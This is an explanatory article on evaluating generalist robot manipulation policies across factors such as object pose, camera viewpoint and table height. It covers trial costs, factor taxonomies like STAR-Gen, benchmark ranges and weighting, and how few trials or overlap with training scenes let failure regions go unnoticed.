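# Evaluating generalist robot policies across object poses, camera viewpoints and other unseen conditions

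## What does it mean to evaluate a robot policy over a factor space?

A generalist robot policy is a single learned controller meant to do many tasks in many settings. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the green block in the pot", and outputs the robot's movements. Its performance depends on conditions such as the positions of the block and camera, the height of the table and the lighting. A policy that works every time on its developers' bench may fail if someone moves the block 15 centimetres to the left. Evaluating a policy over a factor space means treating each condition as a variable and measuring how the policy's score changes as the variables change.

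Most generalist policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs robot actions. A well-known example is *π0* (read "pi-zero"; Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). At each step, π0 receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and it outputs a chunk of the next 50 actions. Its developers pre-trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. A lab that wants to use π0 for its own tasks then fine-tunes it, which means training it a little longer on demonstrations that a person recorded by steering the lab's robot.

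Even for the strongest current systems, a single success rate means little unless we know the conditions under which it was measured. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on physical robots, and found that the agents rival the VLAs. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, the best VLA completed 84% of its trials on a Franka research arm. Without that preparation, on tasks that local evaluators made up in places such as offices, homes and factories, no system completed more than 13% of its trials in any category of task. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed as well as the places.

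### What one trial involves

A trial is one run of the policy on a task from one starting condition. Somebody resets the scene, the policy runs, and somebody scores the result.

The scene must be reset carefully, because small differences at the start can change the outcome. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the operator lays a transparent image of the target layout over the live camera view and moves the objects until the two match. While the policy runs, a person stands by to stop the robot if it is about to break something. Scoring requires judgement. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of the three authors present counted this as a failure and the third counted it as a success. To guard against such disagreements,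 *RoboDojo* has three evaluators score every trial blind and averages their scores.

All this takes human time, and renting more computers doesn't make robot tests run faster. The website Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators. Few groups can do that, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical constraints often limit an evaluation to 10 to 60 trials.

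Some of the manual work can be avoided. *AutoEval* (2025) uses a second learned policy to put the objects back and labels successes automatically, so a person spends only a minute or two per 50 trials correcting its mistakes. *ScaleEvals* (2026) drops resets altogether and uses acrylic barriers to keep the objects within the robot's reach. But a robot that can reset objects still can't easily raise its table or move its camera, so testing across many conditions remains mostly manual. *X2Real* (2026) also notes that even with automatic resets, the number of available robots and test environments limits the number of trials.

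### Factors, configurations and the performance function

A factor is a condition that an evaluator can vary separately. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a group of changes that people recognise as one kind and that affect the task in a common way. For example, all changes to the light belong to the factor "lighting".

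The evaluator picks $d$ factors and lists the values each may take. A configuration $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is one choice of value for every factor, and the factor space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all configurations. The performance function $f$ maps each configuration $x$ to the average score the policy would get over many runs from $x$.

$f(x)$ is an average because policies are partly random. π0 starts each chunk of actions from random noise, so two trials with identical starts can end differently, and one trial gives only a noisy estimate of $f(x)$.

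The function also depends on factors the evaluator did not list. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran a shirt-folding policy from four fixed starting layouts, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it from the same four layouts, and it succeeded in none of 8. The factors they controlled had not changed, so presumably something else in the room had, and the old values of $f$ no longer held.

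### Three goals

An evaluator may want the average of $f$ over the conditions the policy will meet in use,

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} p(x)\, f(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the time that configuration $x$ comes up. A buyer comparing two policies for the same kitchen needs this number. It requires an estimate of $p$, and people seldom have a good one. A plain success rate over test trials estimates this average only if the tester drew the conditions in the same proportions as the kitchen will.

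A developer is more likely to want the whole map, meaning the value of $f$ at every configuration, because it shows where the policy is weak and so where more demonstrations might help. The average can't replace it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting layouts, five times each, and got overall success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth, so an average of about 75% doesn't describe how either policy behaved from any of those four.

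Someone deciding whether to deploy a robot at all will care most about the configurations where $f$ is low. A connected patch of these configurations is a failure region. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides the study of failures into three tasks. Falsification means finding any one case in which the system violates its specification. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable failure. Failure probability estimation estimates how often failures happen overall, which is again an average, with each failure counted as 1 and everything else as 0.

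The three goals need very different numbers of trials. If an evaluator runs 100 trials at configurations drawn at random in proportion to $p$, the measured success rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whether the factor space has a thousand configurations or a billion. The same trials leave nearly all configurations on the map untested, and the evaluator can fill in their scores only by assuming that similar configurations get similar scores. The trials may also miss rare failures entirely. If the policy fails in 1% of conditions, 100 random trials have about a 37% chance of finding no failures.

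### A factor space small enough to test in full

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the whole map in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their study is a good running example because they first ran a trial at every usable configuration, which evaluators can almost never do.

They fine-tuned π0 on a single UR5e industrial arm for three table-top tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a green block inside. The policy received images from one camera on the arm's wrist and one external "scene camera". They varied three factors and recorded demonstrations for only some of their values.

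| Factor | Values in the fine-tuning demonstrations | Values added for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object position, on an 11 × 11 grid | bottom-left and top-right quadrants | top-left and bottom-right quadrants |
| Table height above a reference level | 1 inch and 3 inches | 2 inches |
| Scene camera position | back, right | back-right |

They kept the lighting and the orientation of the objects constant, along with the arm's starting position, give or take small differences between demonstrations.

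This makes 121 × 3 × 3 = 1,089 nominal configurations per task, but the arm can't reach all of them. Depending on the table height, it can reach between 86 and 93 of the 121 grid positions, for a total of 268 pairs of position and height. With three cameras, that leaves 804 configurations each for the blue block and the cup. The pot task has only 723, because the block, the lid and the pot can't start on top of one another. So about a quarter of the nominal space is unusable in the blue block and cup tasks, and about a third in the pot task. An evaluator who sampled from the nominal grid without checking would waste trials on positions where no policy could succeed.

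The total is 2,331 trials. Each took roughly a minute, including the time to set up the next scene, or about 39 hours of uninterrupted work in total. The team assumed that the policy's randomness was negligible because it behaved consistently when they repeated a configuration. That is a reasonable way to save labour, though any remaining randomness is still in the data. Because they had results for every trial, they could simulate a budget of 100 trials and check the resulting estimates against the full results. Choosing those trials adaptively typically saved 20 to 40 of them compared with choosing at random.

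Liao and colleagues scored trials on graded scales with half-point steps, rather than as plain success or failure. The maximum score was 2 for the blue block, 3 for the cup and 6 for the pot. On the pot scale, a trial scores 2 once the arm has lifted the lid, 4.5 once it has grabbed the block, and 6 when the block drops into the pot.

Grading records how much of a task a policy completes, even when it fails. Snyder and colleagues point out that a policy that gets through 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. One of the policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested on serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, yet it flipped the pancake in all 23 and usually failed when picking it up afterwards. On the G1 humanoid, Nguyen and colleagues saw no policy complete any of five tasks, while average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Grading matters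 even more for a map than for an average, because a map of binary outcomes is zero wherever the policy never succeeds and doesn't show whether the arm stopped just short of the block or went nowhere near it.

Graded scores also have problems. An average of 3 out of 6 on the pot task could mean that half the trials succeeded and the other half failed completely, or that the arm took off the lid every time, approached the block and then stalled without ever putting it in the pot. Averaging also gives every half point equal weight, so moving from 10 to 5 centimetres away from the lid counts as much as grabbing the block. The scale also depends on what its designers care about. The benchmark in *RoboChallenge* (2025) subtracts half a point for each retry, so a clumsy success can score lower than a neat attempt that failed at the last step. Nguyen and colleagues report both the success rate and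 the average progress, which seems safest.

### How fast the space grows

Three factors are not many. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test suite, varies seven, among them camera view, lighting and the wording of the instruction. Give each of seven factors just five levels and the number of configurations is

$$5^7 = 78{,}125.$$

At one minute per trial, that is 54 days of continuous testing, or about 163 eight-hour working days. Five levels is also coarse. Liao and colleagues used 121 levels for object position alone. Using 121 levels instead of five for one factor gives 1,890,625 configurations, or about three and a half years of continuous testing. These totals allow only one trial per configuration, for one task and one version of one policy, and the testing would have to be repeated after the next round of fine-tuning.

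### Unseen and untested

Every realistic evaluation therefore leaves most configurations untested, meaning that the evaluator runs no trials on them. A configuration is unseen if it is absent from the policy's training data. Tested and untested configurations can each be seen or unseen, and all four combinations occur.

The study by Liao and colleagues shows the difference between unseen and untested conditions. A table height of 2 inches was unseen in the demonstrations but thoroughly tested by the end of the full evaluation. If the team had stopped after 100 trials on the cup task, 704 of the 804 configurations would have been untested, including many with only familiar values, such as a position in the bottom-left quadrant with a table height of 1 inch and the camera at the back. Demonstrations covered about half the position grid, two of three heights and two of three cameras, so only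 around two-ninths of the space has a familiar value on every factor.

More demonstrations can cover an unseen condition, but learning how the policy performs in an untested one takes a trial in that condition or a prediction from trials in others. A policy won't necessarily fail in an unseen or untested condition. It may well succeed in unseen conditions, which is what people mean when they say that it generalises, and it may fail in conditions that its demonstrations covered.

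An evaluator can tell from the trial log which configurations are untested, but it is harder to know which ones the policy didn't see in training. Liao and colleagues note that developers don't commonly release the training data along with a policy. Gao and colleagues observe that even with the data, it can be hard to say what counts as new relative to a very large dataset. They therefore measure change from a chosen base task, and in their own benchmark they record demonstrations of that task in the scene where they will test the policy.

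The same difficulty applies to π0. Its pre-training data included a UR5e arm with a wrist camera and an over-the-shoulder camera, and some of those images may resemble the back-right view that Liao and colleagues held out. In their study, "unseen" means absent from the 120 to 160 demonstrations they recorded for each task, not necessarily from π0's pre-training data.

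## Which factors should an evaluation vary?

Liao and colleagues varied object position, table height and camera position. The same policy might have looked stronger or weaker if they had varied the lighting, the colour of the cup or the wording of the instruction instead. Evaluators still have to choose which factors to vary if they move the robot to a new room, because too many things change at once to tell which one affected the policy. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, point out that when a policy does worse on a new kitchen countertop, either the counter's appearance or its height could be responsible. An evaluator can find out which only by varying the two separately.

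STAR-Gen (Systematic Taxonomy of the Axes of Robot Generalization), by Gao and colleagues, is the most detailed list of factors an evaluation could vary. It sorts changes by which of the policy's inputs and outputs they affect: the camera images, the instruction or the robot's actions.

### A base task and its perturbations

The evaluator starts from a base task, which is something a user wants the robot to do, such as "put carrot on plate". Formally, a task is a triple

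$$\tau = (p_\tau(s_0),\ l_\tau,\ R_\tau),$$

where $p_\tau(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting states, $l_\tau$ is the instruction, and $R_\tau$ maps everything that happens in a trial to 1 for success or 0 for failure. The starting states determine the distribution of first camera images, $p_\tau(o_0)$.

A perturbation turns $\tau$ into a new task $\tau'$. Gao and colleagues apply three tests to it:

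- It is visual if $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau'}(o_0)$, so that the first images differ.
- It is semantic if $l_\tau \neq l_{\tau'}$, so that the instruction differs.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, meaning one that succeeds at the task, would have to act differently.

One perturbation can meet several of these conditions. If the evaluator moves the external camera half a metre to the side, the images change but the instruction and the correct motion do not, because the carrot, the plate and the arm have not moved. This perturbation is purely visual. Moving the carrot instead is both visual and behavioural, because the images change and the gripper must travel to a different spot. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same is purely behavioural, and the policy can detect the difference only by lifting it.

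These labels describe the kind of change but not its size. Shifting the carrot by 1 centimetre or by 30 gets the same label. Gao and colleagues considered measuring an "edit distance" between tasks, but left it out because such distances are hard to define. A "purely visual" change is also not necessarily easy. When the camera moves, the policy must map positions in the image to positions on the table differently, which may be harder than reaching a little further for a carrot.

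### Factors, axes and categories

STAR-Gen groups similar factors into axes, and axes into categories. For example, lighting, blur and contrast make up the axis Image Augmentations. A category contains all the axes that change the same combination of images, instruction and behaviour. At least one of the three must change, so there are $2^3 - 1 = 7$ categories, with 22 axes in total.

| Category | Axes, with an example of each |
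|---|---|
| Visual | Image Augmentations (dimmer light); Visual Scene (a red sink, or extra objects nearby); Visual Task Object (an orange plate); Viewpoint (a moved camera) |
| Semantic | Object Properties ("the orange object" for the carrot); Language Rephrase ("lift" and "place" for "put"); Multi-Object Referencing ("the object that is in the sink"); Human Affordances (asking for something to clean up a mess with); Internet Knowledge (a typo, or "the same color as a basketball") |
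| Behavioural | Hidden Object (a heavier carrot); Hidden Scene (a more slippery surface) |
| Visual and behavioural | Object Poses (a moved carrot); Interacting Scene (a lower table); Morphed Objects (a baby carrot); Robot Embodiment (a new gripper); Symmetry (doing the task with the other arm) |
| Semantic and behavioural | Motion Adverbs ("slowly"); Spatial Multi-Object ("in sink" for "on plate"); Noun Grounding (the knife that is already in view); Action Verbs ("rotate" for "pick") |
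| Visual and semantic | New Object Property (a blue cup replaces a purple one, and the instruction names the colour) |
| All three | New Object (a zucchini replaces the carrot) |

In these terms, Liao and colleagues covered three of the 22 axes: Object Poses, Interacting Scene and Viewpoint.

The seven categories are complete for any policy that takes in images and an instruction and outputs actions. A policy with touch sensors or a microphone would need more categories. The axes are a subjective grouping, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, extra objects on the table belong to Visual Scene if the arm can ignore them and to Interacting Scene if it has to steer around them. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark, adopted 14 of the axes and made lighting a separate one.

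### The taxonomy on physical robots

Gao and colleagues first applied STAR-Gen to a setup based on Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They rebuilt one of its toy-kitchen sinks and chose four base tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, flipping a pot upright, and putting a plate in the sink. They trained three open-source VLAs (OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0) on Bridge V2 together with 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task. They ran five trials per model in each of the four base conditions and 55 perturbed ones, 885 trials in total. The perturbations covered 13 of the 22 axes.

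The team put much of its effort into changing only one factor at a time. They periodically compared the live camera image with the demonstrations and readjusted the scene when the two no longer matched. To lower the table relative to the robot, they raised the robot. To change the sink's colour, they recoloured its pixels in every image before passing the image to the policy.

The following totals count the three models' successes on the axes that involve the images but not the instruction, so they exclude New Object and other axes that also change the wording.

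| Condition | Category | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Base tasks | none | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Visual Task Object | visual | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| Interacting Scene (lower table) | visual and behavioural | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| Visual Scene | visual | 69 of 120 (58%) |
| Object Poses | visual and behavioural | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Morphed Objects | visual and behavioural | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Viewpoint | visual | 8 of 60 (13%) |

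Gao and colleagues conclude that policies handle purely visual changes better than behavioural ones, except for changes in Viewpoint, and advise researchers to concentrate on behavioural axes and Viewpoint. Their results show the difficulty of Viewpoint more clearly than the general gap between visual and behavioural changes. Lowering the table reduced performance no more than recolouring the sink or adding objects did, and the low behavioural scores come largely from objects of a new size or shape.

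Results from single conditions are even noisier. Five of the eight successes on Viewpoint came from π0 putting the knife on the plate. But π0 failed all five times when the camera was moved in the carrot task, which starts from the same scene. Testing only the knife task would have made π0 look robust to camera moves.

If the categories are meaningful, a model that does well on one visual axis should also do well on the others. Gao and colleagues tested this by correlating the models' success rates on pairs of axes. The average correlation was 0.84 between visual axes, 0.87 between semantic-and-behavioural axes and 0.36 between visual-and-behavioural axes, compared with 0.02 for pairs from different categories. Semantic axes were the exception, with an average correlation of −0.07. Gao and colleagues suggest that different semantic axes require very different kinds of reasoning. For example,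 π0 succeeded in all five trials when told to "lift carrot and place on plate", but never when told to "put the object that is on the counter on the plate".

But these correlations are all based on three models, and with three data points a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 0.87 comes from a single pair of axes, with ten trials per model on each. If OpenVLA had failed the one trial in which it rotated the knife, the correlation would have been 0.50. The categories are a good checklist, but this evidence is too weak to justify testing one axis and skipping related ones.

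The other case study used the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot and harder tasks, such as tightening a water bottle and folding a dress. It had 17 base tasks and 68 perturbations on seven axes. Gao and colleagues report 390 trials of three models, or about one and a half trials per condition for each model. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device made more progress than the other two models throughout. It also coped with instructions in a new language, on which the others failed almost entirely. The study shows that the taxonomy fits longer tasks, but it has too few trials to judge any single condition.

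### New compared with what?

A large training set may already contain many examples of a condition that differs from the base task. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, therefore compare each test condition with the training data. A condition is in-distribution if some demonstration matches both its first image and its correct actions. It requires visual generalisation if some demonstrations contain the right actions but none of those demonstrations looks like the test scene, and behavioural generalisation if no demonstration contains the right actions. For example, moving a carrot 15 centimetres to the left is a visual and behavioural perturbation of the base task, but the resulting condition is in-distribution for a policy whose training data include a carrot in that spot.

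A million demonstrations are too many to compare with a test scene by hand, so RADAR first uses the internal representations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) to find the 20 to 50 most similar ones. A vision-language model then compares each of these with the test scene. In controlled experiments, RADAR's best classification accuracy was 92.5% for picking and placing objects, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 64.3% for folding a dress. Most of its errors involved changes that are hard to see, such as a slightly rotated bag.

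On 35 of the Bridge V2 test conditions, RADAR's labels matched the original STAR-Gen labels 77.1% of the time. None of the demonstrations it retrieved from Bridge V2 contained the exact behaviour a test condition required, which left only the newly recorded base-task demonstrations for comparison. This supports the decision to measure change from the base task in that study. An evaluator would have to check again for a policy trained on far more data. RADAR may be least reliable for changes in camera viewpoint, because very different views may make the comparison harder.

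### What earlier benchmarks varied

Lists of factors are older than the current VLAs. Xing, Gupta and colleagues, in *KitchenShift* (2021), tested policies in a simulated kitchen under changes such as lighting, camera view and texture. Xie and colleagues count seven factors there, with fewer than ten settings each. Their own simulator, Factor World, offers 19 tasks and 11 factors with over 100 settings each:

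- lighting and distractor objects;
- the texture, size, shape and position of the objects;
- the textures of the table and floor;
- the positions of the camera and table;
- the starting pose of the arm.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay et al., 2024) tests policies on 20 simulated tasks under 14 kinds of change, including changes to the physical properties of objects.

Gao and colleagues mapped these three benchmarks onto STAR-Gen and found no semantic axis in any of them, and no Object Poses axis in *THE COLOSSEUM*. The benchmarks' lists of factors reflect what was easy to build as well as what matters. On their physical robot, Xie and colleagues tested only lighting, distractors, backgrounds, table textures and camera pose, which they changed by turning the robot's head. They varied table position and height only in simulation because changing them on the real setup was impractical.

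Newer benchmarks don't always vary more factors. *REALM* has 15 perturbations, including changes to object mass, which isn't visible in images. *EBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, has only four settings: a new background, a new object, a reworded instruction and a mix of all three. None of these deliberately changes the camera's viewpoint or the object's pose, so a policy could do well on all four and still fail when the camera moves slightly.

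### Turning poses and viewpoints into numbers

"Object pose" and "camera viewpoint" each cover several quantities. A rigid object's pose takes six numbers: three for position ($x$, $y$, $z$) and three for orientation (roll, pitch and yaw, the rotations about three perpendicular axes). An object standing upright on a flat table needs only three, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. Liao and colleagues varied only the two position numbers.

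A camera's pose also takes six numbers, but plain $x$, $y$ and $z$ are awkward, since a camera that slides sideways without turning soon loses sight of the scene. It is more convenient to place the camera on a sphere around the centre of the scene, $\mathbf{m}$. Its position is then

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{m} + r\,(\cos\phi\cos\theta,\ \cos\phi\sin\theta,\ \sin\phi),$$

where $r$ is the distance, $\theta$ the azimuth (how far round the scene the camera stands) and $\phi$ the elevation (how high above it). Three more angles give the direction in which the camera points and its tilt. The width of the field of view is a further setting, which belongs to the lens.

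*LIBERO-Plus*, the simulated test suite with seven factors, varies these parts of the viewpoint separately:

- Distance: the camera moves back along its line of sight, to between 1.01 and 2 times the original distance.
- Position on the sphere: azimuth and elevation change within cones of 15° to 75°.
- Pointing direction: the camera stays in place and turns by 2° to 10°.

If a camera is 1 metre from the centre of the scene, swinging it 15° around the scene moves it about 26 centimetres, and 75° moves it about 1.2 metres. Turning it 10° in place shifts the centre of its view by about 18 centimetres. At twice the distance, an object takes up about a quarter as many pixels. The camera never moves closer than its original distance, so the suite doesn't test close-up views where part of the workspace is outside the image.

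The target object's position and orientation change at random, as long as the instruction still identifies the object. For example, if the robot is told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl has to stay next to the box.

| Factor in *LIBERO-Plus* | What changes | Test variants |
|---|---|---|
| Object layout | extra objects from a set of 416, or a new pose for the target | 1,525 |
| Camera viewpoint | distance, position on the sphere, pointing direction | 1,599 |
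| Robot's initial state | joint angles, by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians) | 1,550 |
| Instruction | added chatter, common-sense descriptions, more reasoning steps | 1,537 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the room and work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | three kinds of blur, fog, distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |

Even this suite leaves out table height and object size, both of which Gao and colleagues tested. STAR-Gen covers short tasks with one change at a time, so it has no axis for reordering the steps of a long task. No list covers every factor, so an evaluator who sees a policy fail for a reason outside the list should add it.

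### How wide a range?

Two benchmarks can both report a "camera" score but test shifts of very different sizes. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for dexterous manipulation, shifts the main camera by at most 7.5° in azimuth, 5° in elevation and 10% in distance. *LIBERO-Plus* goes up to 75° and double the distance. A policy that tolerates only small camera shifts could look robust on the first and fail on the second.

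A factor's range affects the result even on a small scale. In Factor World, Xie and colleagues drew camera and table positions from ranges of ±2.5, ±5 and ±7.5 centimetres, both in training and in testing. As the range widened, the gap between success in the training environments and in new ones roughly doubled. A factor's difficulty therefore depends on its range, and widening only one factor's range can change how the factors rank.

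*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that generalisation tests specify what changes, by how much, and what the training covered. *EBench*, for example, tests policies on new textures, objects and wordings, but its training data already vary in all of these respects. A good score therefore means that a policy can handle another new texture after training on many. It doesn't show how well a policy trained against a single background would generalise.

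The range for each factor should reflect the place where the robot will work. A camera bolted to the robot's frame may shift by a few degrees over its life, while one that customers put on a shelf could end up almost anywhere. Some factors need no range because the operator can control them. Xie and colleagues left the arm's starting pose out of their study because operators can usually hold it constant, whereas *LIBERO-Plus* treats it as one of its seven factors, and each choice makes sense for different users. Where it is easy to keep a camera or a table in place, doing so may help more than testing how well the policy performs when they move.

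### Weighting the conditions

A single overall score also depends on how much weight each condition gets. Benchmarks generally have no estimate of $p(x)$, how often each configuration comes up in use, so the weights come from their designers' choices.

*LIBERO-Plus* started with 2,000 candidate variants for each factor, 14,000 in total. It tested several models on them, removed the variants that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. This filtering keeps strong models from all scoring near 100%, but it also makes the remaining variants harder than a random draw from the stated ranges. The factors also no longer count equally, since sensor noise has about 1.5 times as many variants as background.

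Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *DIVA* that the suite's total score weights every variant equally instead of averaging the seven factor scores. Their method for reducing the influence of irrelevant parts of the image raised the score of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT from 69.6 to 72.6. Averaging the seven factor scores would have given the original model 71.4, a 1.8-point increase that is more than half as large as the method's improvement.

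Weighting the factors to match a particular site can change the score far more. From the published factor scores, the original model would get about 91% at a site where only the lighting and background vary, in equal parts, and about 53% at one where only the object layout and the arm's starting pose vary. Anyone can do this calculation if a benchmark publishes its scores by factor. The result is still rough, because it depends on how widely the benchmark varied each factor and on its removal of easy variants. A user who expects the cup to be within 5 centimetres of its usual place on most days needs trials concentrated in that range, which reweighting the seven factor averages cannot provide.

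## How can a test suite miss the conditions in which a policy fails?

A test suite is the set of tasks and starting conditions that an evaluator runs. It covers a small part of the factor space, so a policy can score well and still have a failure region elsewhere. Evaluators often miss such a region because they run too few trials. But extra trials don't help if they all start from scenes the policy trained on, or if the policy can pass without the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

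### Too few trials

Suppose a policy always fails in a region that makes up a share $p$ of the factor space. A trial at a random configuration misses the region with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ independent trials all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Liao and colleagues note that published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. If 15 trials are drawn uniformly at random from the space of test conditions, there is a $0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$ chance that they all miss a region covering 5% of that space. A 95% chance of at least one trial in the region takes 59 trials, or about $3/p$ trials for a region covering a small fraction $p$ of the space.

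| Share of the space where the policy fails | Chance that 15 trials all miss it | Chance that 50 trials all miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 61% | 299 |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 59 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.5% | 29 |

These numbers are optimistic. If the policy fails only half the time inside the 5% region, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes 119 trials. Because a single failure looks like bad luck, the evaluator may want to see two. A 95% chance of that takes 93 trials, even when the policy always fails in the region. The trials also have to be on the same task, since the policy may fail in different places on different tasks. A benchmark with 40 tasks and 15 trials each has 600 trials, but only 15 for finding any one task's failure region.

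The formula also assumes that every trial uses a new random configuration, but many evaluators repeat a few layouts. Ten random layouts run five times each make 50 trials, but they have a 60% chance of missing a 5% region, compared with 8% for 50 different layouts. Repeats help measure a policy's randomness but may add little else. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy for putting an energy bar on a tray, running it twice from each of ten layouts. It failed both times from three layouts and succeeded both times from the other seven.

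A success rate from a few trials is also imprecise. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to express this. If a policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ trials, the lower limit $p_L$ is the true success rate at which $k$ or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

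NVIDIA, which makes a simulated benchmark called RoboLab, gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, it narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. For 15 successes in 15 trials, the interval runs from 78% to 100%, so a policy that fails a fifth of the time could still get a perfect score on a typical evaluation.

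The interval applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled. If all 1,030 trials used the same camera position, they provide a quite precise estimate of the success rate at that position but no estimate for any other.

### What an average hides

A policy that always fails in 5% of conditions and succeeds 98% of the time in the rest has an average success rate of $0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 93\%$, the same as a policy that succeeds 93% of the time in every condition. If the second policy drops a cup, it can try again, and at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 99.5% of the time. Retrying won't help the first policy if it failed because the cup is in the wrong corner of the table and the cup is still there.

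Failures can be even more concentrated than in this example. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that controls a simulated arm and puts a square nut on a peg. They ran it 50 times from each of 80 starting states, which differed in the nut's position and orientation. It succeeded in 86% of the 4,000 trials, and the 20 hardest states accounted for 94.8% of the failures. The policy therefore succeeded about 47% of the time from those 20 states and about 99% of the time from the other 60.

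Some of this concentration comes from picking out the hardest states after seeing the results. But if every state had the same 86% success rate, chance alone would put only a little over a third of the failures in the worst quarter. Gaps in the training data don't explain the pattern either, because Ankile and colleagues spread the training episodes' starting states evenly over the whole range. The main caveat is that they trained this policy for a single task in simulation, and a generalist policy's failures might be more scattered. However, the shirt-folding policies described earlier, which ran on physical arms, also failed mostly from one or two of five layouts.

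Difficulty can also depend on a combination of factors. Ankile and colleagues recorded human operators steering a physical arm to put a pen in a holder. The operators took longest when the pen lay close to the robot's base and pointed towards it, but took a typical amount of time when a pen at nearly the same distance pointed away. An evaluator who varied the pen's position but not its orientation could miss the hard cases. Liao and colleagues kept the orientation of their objects constant, so even their complete map of three factors can't show hard cases that depend on orientation.

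Fifteen random trials of the nut policy would contain about two failures on average, which is probably enough to show that the policy sometimes fails but not that its failures cluster. If evaluators publish the starting condition and result of every trial, rather than only the success rate, readers can at least combine several evaluations and look for clusters.

### Testing on the training scenes

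LIBERO is the simulated benchmark on which developers of VLAs most often report results, but *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should carry over what it already knows. Three of its suites have ten tasks each. The tasks in LIBERO-Spatial differ in where objects are, those in LIBERO-Object differ in which object the robot must pick up, and those in LIBERO-Goal differ in what the robot should do with the same objects in the same arrangement. A fourth suite has 100 tasks, which are more varied and include a set of longer ones called LIBERO-Long.

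VLA developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, background and goal are identical in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the images. A policy that had memorised one motion per task could therefore score well if the gripper tolerates such small shifts.

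Zhou and colleagues varied the standard LIBERO tasks in several ways and ran OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 trials per task. Scores that exceed 90% on the standard tasks fell close to zero when they moved the objects or modified the task, though π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. Changing the objects' appearance, the background or the wording lowered scores less, but the effect varied between models.

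They also moved an object gradually away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4. If the units are metres, these shifts are 20 and 40 centimetres, which are large on a tabletop but well within what a person would expect a robot to handle.

A policy that fails after a large shift has not necessarily memorised its movements. It may look for the object and still be unable to reach accurately into an area that no demonstration covered. Other tests by Zhou and colleagues give stronger evidence of memorisation. In a task where the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, they removed the bottle, and the robot still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. A policy that used the camera images to find the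 bottle would have done neither. These are individual examples rather than success rates, so they show that memorised movements can produce a high score but not how much of each model's score comes from them.

The overlap also makes it hard to tell policies apart. In *LIBERO-Plus*, six models that scored between 94% and 98% on the original tasks scored between 4% and 60% after the camera moved.

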